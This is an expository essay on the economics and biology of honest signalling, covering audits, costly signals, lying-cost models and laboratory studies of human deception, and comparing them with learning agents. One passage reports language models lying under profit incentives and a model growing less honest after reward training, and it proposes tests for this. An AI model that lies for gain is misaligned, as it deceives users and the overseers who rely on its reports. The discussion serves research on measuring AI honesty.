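The experiment shows that useful signals can emerge without a direct reward for communicating. It provides less evidence about honesty between rivals, because the signals helped the other robots in both kinds of population. Relatedness may matter for robots as it does for animals. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots in such swarms can give up some of their chance of survival to help robots with which they share information.

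### Who pays for honesty

Under the handicap principle, honest senders give something up with every signal, while under an audit the receiver uses resources to check. Suppose the buyer in the dataset market never audits, but a seller has to destroy some money whenever it calls an item "good". This can work only if a sale is worth more to sellers of good items. Suppose a sale earns them 10, because satisfied buyers return, while a successful lie still earns 4. If sellers have to destroy slightly more than 4 per claim, nobody lies. For every 100 items, of which 60 are good, honest sellers destroy about 240. A buyer committed to audits at a cost of 1 each would get the same honesty for about 24, and honest sellers would pay nothing.

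The wasteful method has the advantage of needing no commitment from the buyer. Once sellers are honest, a buyer who audits is tempted to stop checking, but a buyer who trusts only costly claims has no reason to change.

Some animals do something closer to auditing. In the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, more fragmented facial spots indicate a better fighter. Chisausky and colleagues report that the markings probably take very few resources to produce, but that other wasps are more aggressive towards weak wasps with the markings of strong ones. The penalty falls mainly on cheats, as it does after an accurate audit. Attacking presumably has drawbacks for the attacker too, so wasps that attacked only to expose cheats would have little reason to continue once all markings were honest. If they fight for other reasons anyway, testing the markings adds no further drawbacks.

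Physical limits can make a separate check unnecessary. A spider that shakes a web reveals its weight to a rival, because a heavier spider shakes the web more. Chisausky and colleagues think that most such signals could be faked, but that faking them would do the animal more harm than good. A male red deer could grow a longer neck to deepen its roar, for example, but the neck would probably harm it in other ways. Animals can also punish a cheat by ignoring its later signals. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* finds that signals that take little effort can evolve between animals with conflicting interests if they meet repeatedly.

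### Meaning, relatedness and inheritance

The cost of a signal can also fix its meaning. In Sobel's cheap-talk games, two messages can swap meanings without changing anyone's payoff. In the chick example, suppose parents fed silent chicks and refused those that begged. Healthy chicks would then bear the cost of begging only to be refused, so they would stay silent too and the inverted language would break down. Wasp markings are closer to a convention, since they cost little to produce and their effect depends on how other wasps respond. An English sentence has an accepted meaning before anyone checks it, so an auditor can call it false.

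Relatedness reduces the conflict between signaller and receiver. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the chick example, a healthy chick gains only 0.3 − 0.27 = 0.03 from food, so a begging cost of 0.03 is enough for honesty. Software agents have no relatives in this sense, but a designer can produce a similar effect by choosing their rewards. The prosocial negotiators of Cao and colleagues, which were rewarded with the sum of both agents' values, behaved like players with a relatedness of 1.

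Evolution and individual learning can follow the same equation, but they draw on different evidence. When penalties are rare but heavy, a single learning seller may tell dozens of lies before it first incurs one. If 1,000 sellers tell one lie each and the buyer audits 2.5 per cent of claims, it catches about 25 liars at once. If less successful sellers leave fewer successors, lying becomes rarer in the next generation, even though most liars were never caught. Rare but heavy penalties can therefore work better on a large population under selection than on one agent learning from its own experience.

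When signals are inherited, however, selection adapts them more slowly to changing conditions. Cambier and colleagues make a similar point about evolved robots, whose communication rules stay the same after training ends. A seller that keeps learning, by contrast, can start lying again soon after it notices that the audits have stopped.

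## How human communication differs

People often tell the truth even when a lie would benefit them and nobody could find out. Economists describe this as an inner cost of lying, such as guilt, that makes a liar worse off even if the lie succeeds. A learning agent has no such deterrent unless its reward penalizes lying or earlier training has left it with something similar.

A small discomfort with lying lets the buyer audit less but doesn't make sellers lie less often. In the inspection game with an audit cost of 1, suppose each lie makes the dataset seller feel worse by an amount worth 1. At an audit rate of a, lying then earns 3 − 10a instead of 4 − 10a, so the seller is indifferent between lying and honesty when the buyer audits 30 per cent of "good" claims instead of 40. Sellers still misreport 37.5 per cent of bad items as good, as they would under a heavier penalty.

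The result is similar if some sellers never lie and the rest feel no guilt. If half of the sellers never lie, the others can lie about 75 per cent of their bad items before audits become worthwhile, so the overall rate of lying about bad items is again 37.5 per cent. The buyer benefits only if more than 62.5 per cent of sellers never lie. At 70 per cent, the buyer never audits, the other sellers lie about every bad item, and the buyer earns 2.4 per item instead of 2.25.

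### Paying to exaggerate

An aversion to lying can have more effect when sellers choose how far to exaggerate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) added a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's game. In his main example, a seller that has data of quality θ and claims quality ρ loses k(ρ − θ)², on top of its usual loss when the order differs from θ + b. A higher k means a larger loss for the same lie. The lying cost could come from guilt, the work of falsifying records, or random audits with fines that grow with the size of the lie.

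Suppose the buyer can work out the true quality from the claim. A seller that exaggerates slightly more gets a slightly larger order, which is worth 2b per unit of extra order, but pays 2k(ρ − θ) per unit of extra claim. No seller gains by changing its claim if

ρ′ = b/(k(ρ − θ))

where ρ′ is how fast the claim rises with quality. Starting from a claim of 0 for worthless data, the exaggeration grows towards b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, a seller with quality 0.5 claims 0.6. The buyer subtracts the exaggeration and orders 0.5, so the seller pays for a lie that deceives nobody. It can't save the cost by telling the truth, because the buyer would read a claim of 0.5 as 0.4. The seller would then lose 0.04, compared with 0.02 when it exaggerates.

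Near the top of the scale, sellers run out of higher claims. All sellers above a cutoff claim a quality of 1, and Kartik proves that some sellers always end up sharing a claim like this, however much lying hurts. Solving his conditions for two levels of bias gives these results:

| Bias b | Lying cost k | Sellers who reveal their exact quality | Largest exaggeration among them | Fall in buyer's expected loss | Fall with no lying cost |
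|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.37 | 95% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 86% | 0.10 | 99.7% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.57 | 62% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 66% | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, unaudited cheap talk conveys nothing, but a moderate dislike of lying is enough for most of the information to get through. The buyer doesn't need to pay for audits or make a commitment.

Exaggeration that the buyer can decode does not prove that the seller has a conscience. Kartik shows that a sender with no lying cost behaves in much the same way if some receivers take claims literally. If a seller exaggerates too much to a credulous buyer, the buyer orders more than the seller wants, so the seller has a selfish reason to hold back.

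### When a tiny lying cost is enough

In Kartik's model, communication approaches ordinary cheap talk as the lying cost shrinks. *Truth and Deception* reaches the opposite result by adding a second cost to the sender when the receiver forms a false belief. For example, a seller might dislike misleading a customer, even with a true statement, or might want the customer to come back.

The model also assumes that language is imperfect. Suppose the seller must describe its data with an industry grade, and the grading rules rate some datasets too high and others too low. The seller knows both the true quality of its data and the grade the rules assign. Its lying cost is c/2 times the squared distance between the grade it reports and the assigned grade. Its deception cost is e/2 times the squared distance between the buyer's and the seller's beliefs about quality. The seller also gains when the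 buyer thinks more highly of the data.

When there is only a lying cost, the seller exaggerates the deserved grade by a fixed amount. The buyer subtracts that amount but cannot remove the errors in the grading. Raising the lying cost reduces the exaggeration but gives the buyer no more information.

A seller that also dislikes deceiving leaves some of the grading errors out of its report, and it leaves out more of them as lying gets cheaper. Suppose quality and grading errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the seller knows the quality exactly, and e is 1. The formulas in *Truth and Deception* then give:

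| Lying cost c | Average exaggeration | Buyer's remaining uncertainty | Seller's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01% | 49 |

Even a very small lying cost can restore almost full communication, but the exaggeration grows without limit as that cost approaches zero. If each extra unit in the report raises the buyer's belief by β, the seller exaggerates until the marginal cost of lying, c times the exaggeration, equals β. The exaggeration is therefore β/c. When c is exactly zero, the seller has no reason to base the report on the grade, and the only equilibrium of this kind is babbling.

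The result depends on the strong assumptions that the deception cost is positive, reports have no upper limit, quality and errors follow normal distributions, and both sides use linear rules. For example, a seller whose scale ends at 1 can't claim to be 99 standard deviations above average. According to the paper, a sender facing such losses would be expected to refuse to communicate if it could. The paper's more practical proposal is a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost, which in this example brings nearly full communication and keeps the seller's loss close to 1.

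### How often people lie

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little. In a typical study, a person rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report.

In these experiments, a lie takes money from the experimenter, not from a partner who trusted the message. Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) instead studied lies that hurt another player. One of two options paid the sender more, and the other paid the receiver more. The receiver chose between them knowing only the sender's message, which could falsely claim that the sender's preferred option was better for the receiver. Gneezy found that people weigh the harm to the other person as well as their own gain. Behnk and Reuben explain in *On Lies and Hard Truths* (2021) that he compared these decisions with a dictator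 game, in which one player decides how to divide the money. The comparison helps to separate a dislike of lying from ordinary generosity.

People may tell more harmful lies less often because fewer of them want the result, rather than because they feel worse about lying. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, show that Gneezy's data also fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Suppose half of the population never lies. If 80 per cent of the others want the selfish option when it does little harm and 40 per cent want it when it does a lot, the lying rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Their own similar experiments confirmed an aversion to lying but could not reject the two-type explanation.

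A seller who never lies needs no audits at any price, but a seller with a moderate aversion to lying may need them because they will lie once the gain is large enough.

### Senders who reveal too much

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested people in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent an unaudited message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver did best by matching the number, but the sender wanted an action d higher than the number, and the experimenters set d at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4.

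People communicated less as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts, and their average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But they revealed more than they would in that equilibrium. When d was 4, messages should have carried no information, but when senders said "5", the true number was more often low than high: 44 per cent of the time it was 1, 29 per cent of the time it was 5, and only 11 per cent of the time it was 7 or 9.

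Two kinds of sender could produce this pattern. An honest sender says "5" when the number is 5, while a liar who expects to be believed says "5" when the number is 1 because that is the action the liar wants the receiver to choose. A receiver who knew the frequencies would choose 3 and earn about 80 points on average, while one who believed the message would earn about 70.

Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of their subjects by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed it, while others exploited such partners or corrected for lies. A model in which people make more mistakes when those mistakes lower their payoff less also fitted the data well. A dislike of lying is therefore only one possible explanation for the extra honesty. Some senders may not have realised how to gain from a lie, or may have chosen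 carelessly.

### Checking half of a claim

Subjects in the earlier experiments could not check anything. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) describes an experiment with 540 subjects at the University of Nottingham in which people could check part of a message. The sender held two cards with values from 1 to 9 and reported their values to the receiver. In half of the sessions, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted, and the receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Each person played 30 rounds with changing partners.

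There were three versions. The receiver saw neither card, or had to pick one to see, or saw the one that the sender picked. Seeing a card was free, and a sender whose lie came to light paid no fine. These are the results with the threshold at 11:

| | No card shown | Receiver picks | Sender picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good hands reported truthfully | 81% | 92% | 85% |
| Bad hands reported truthfully | 12% | 19% | 20% |
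| Receiver's correct decisions | 52% | 78% | 77% |

Checks helped receivers a great deal but hardly changed how often senders lied about bad hands, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Senders who were caught lying did no worse than if they had admitted a bad hand, since receivers nearly always rejected hands that senders called bad.

The checks changed the size of the lies. When the receiver could pick a card to check, senders inflated 42 per cent of bad hands to exactly 11, compared with 22 per cent without checks. For example, a sender with a 6 and a 3 could claim a 6 and a 5 and hope that the receiver would look at the 6. Receivers looked at the higher claim only 65 per cent of the time, so they also caught many lies about the lower card. They found a false claim in 30 per cent of their checks of hands that senders claimed were good.

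People lied far more here than in the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected. Burdea and colleagues put the usual lying rate in individual tasks at about 20 per cent, and mention other cheap-talk games in which it was close to 80 per cent. In each version with a threshold of 11, at most two of the 48 senders never misreported a hand. The researchers suggest that a conflict of interest may weaken the aversion to lying, or that subjects saw false claims as part of the game. Either way, honesty rates from private die-roll tasks are a poor guide to how honest people will be with a rival.

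### Signals that nobody can call a lie

The aversion to lying depends on shared meaning, because a person can't feel guilty about a false statement in a code that means nothing yet. Számadó and colleagues used such a code in a laboratory game with 196 students in Budapest. The students played in groups of up to 20, either as receivers or as signallers of high or low quality. Signallers chose between two abstract symbols. Every signaller wanted a prize of 1,200 forints, but the receiver did better by giving it only to high-quality signallers.

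In some treatments, both symbols cost a signaller the same. In others, one symbol cost 1,500 forints more than the other for everyone. In the rest, it cost 1,500 more for low-quality signallers but only 200 more for high-quality ones, so a low-quality signaller who imitated a high-quality one paid more than the prize was worth. Separately, the experimenters varied whether high-quality signallers paid for the more expensive symbol, used it for free or received a small payment for using it.

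Signals matched the sender's quality 49 per cent of the time with equal costs, 56 per cent with the same extra cost for everybody, and 71 per cent when imitation was especially expensive. How much honest signallers paid made no significant difference, with the share of matching signals between 57 and 60 per cent. This supports the biologists who attribute honesty to what a cheat would lose. Even in the best treatments, receivers made the right decision only 58 per cent of the time. With equal costs, people were no more honest than chance, much like learning agents that have their own symbols and no reason to agree on a truthful code.

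### What separates people from learning agents

A reinforcement learner trained from scratch has no inner aversion to lying by design, but whether it is less honest than people has to be measured, and the available comparison is indirect. In Cai and Wang's game, people still revealed a good deal when the bias, d, was 4, which is half the length of the scale. Condorelli and Furlan's learners conveyed almost nothing at biases above 0.3 of the scale. But the two studies used different numbers of states and different payoffs, and people had at most a few dozen rounds to learn.

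Conscience is an inferred explanation for why people reveal more than the theory predicts. People bring a language and habits of trust to the laboratory, and Cai and Wang's alternative explanations do not involve guilt. A learning agent that keeps exploring might also reveal more than the theory predicts, because it makes more mistakes when they reduce its reward only slightly.

Different language models lie at very different rates under the same incentive, and one small model scored lower on honesty after it was trained on profit. From these measurements, one can infer that a model has something like an inner aversion to lying from its earlier training, and that training on reward weakens it. But a model might instead be following a learned rule about which statements are acceptable, or might fail to detect that a lie would be profitable.

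Experiments on people suggest how to distinguish a model that never lies from one that is only moderately averse to lying. An experimenter could raise the gain from a lie in small steps and record when, if ever, the model starts to lie. The experimenter should also let the model choose the outcome directly, without sending a message, as in Gneezy's comparison, because a model that declines the selfish outcome there may be generous rather than truthful. Repeating the test during training on reward would show whether the model comes to lie for smaller gains.

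### Whether people also learn to lie

One could object that people, too, may learn to lie when audits are rare. Tax records provide some evidence. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

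In an experiment in Denmark, taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers or banks reported to the tax authority, but a substantial share of the income that nobody else reported. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit both led people to declare more of the
second kind. People therefore respond to audits they have experienced, as a learning seller does, and also to audits they have only read about. The contrast between the two kinds of income suggests that Danish taxpayers are honest largely because their lies would be easy to detect. But the experiment compared audited people with unaudited ones over a short period, so it does not show that honest taxpayers start lying after years without audits.

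Laboratory evidence of such a decline is weak. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds, and Burdea and colleagues found only mild learning over 30. Neither experiment made audits rarer over time, and both were far shorter than a learning agent's training.

People can also become less honest because of their peers. Innes and Mitra (2012), in *Is Dishonesty Contagious?*, ran deception experiments in Arizona, California and India, modelled on Gneezy's, and found that people are more likely to lie when they believe that most of their peers do. In the dataset market where 70 per cent of sellers never lie, the buyer does not audit and the other 30 per cent lie about every bad item. If another 10 per cent of all sellers followed their example, the lying rate would reach 40 per cent and the buyer would have to start auditing.
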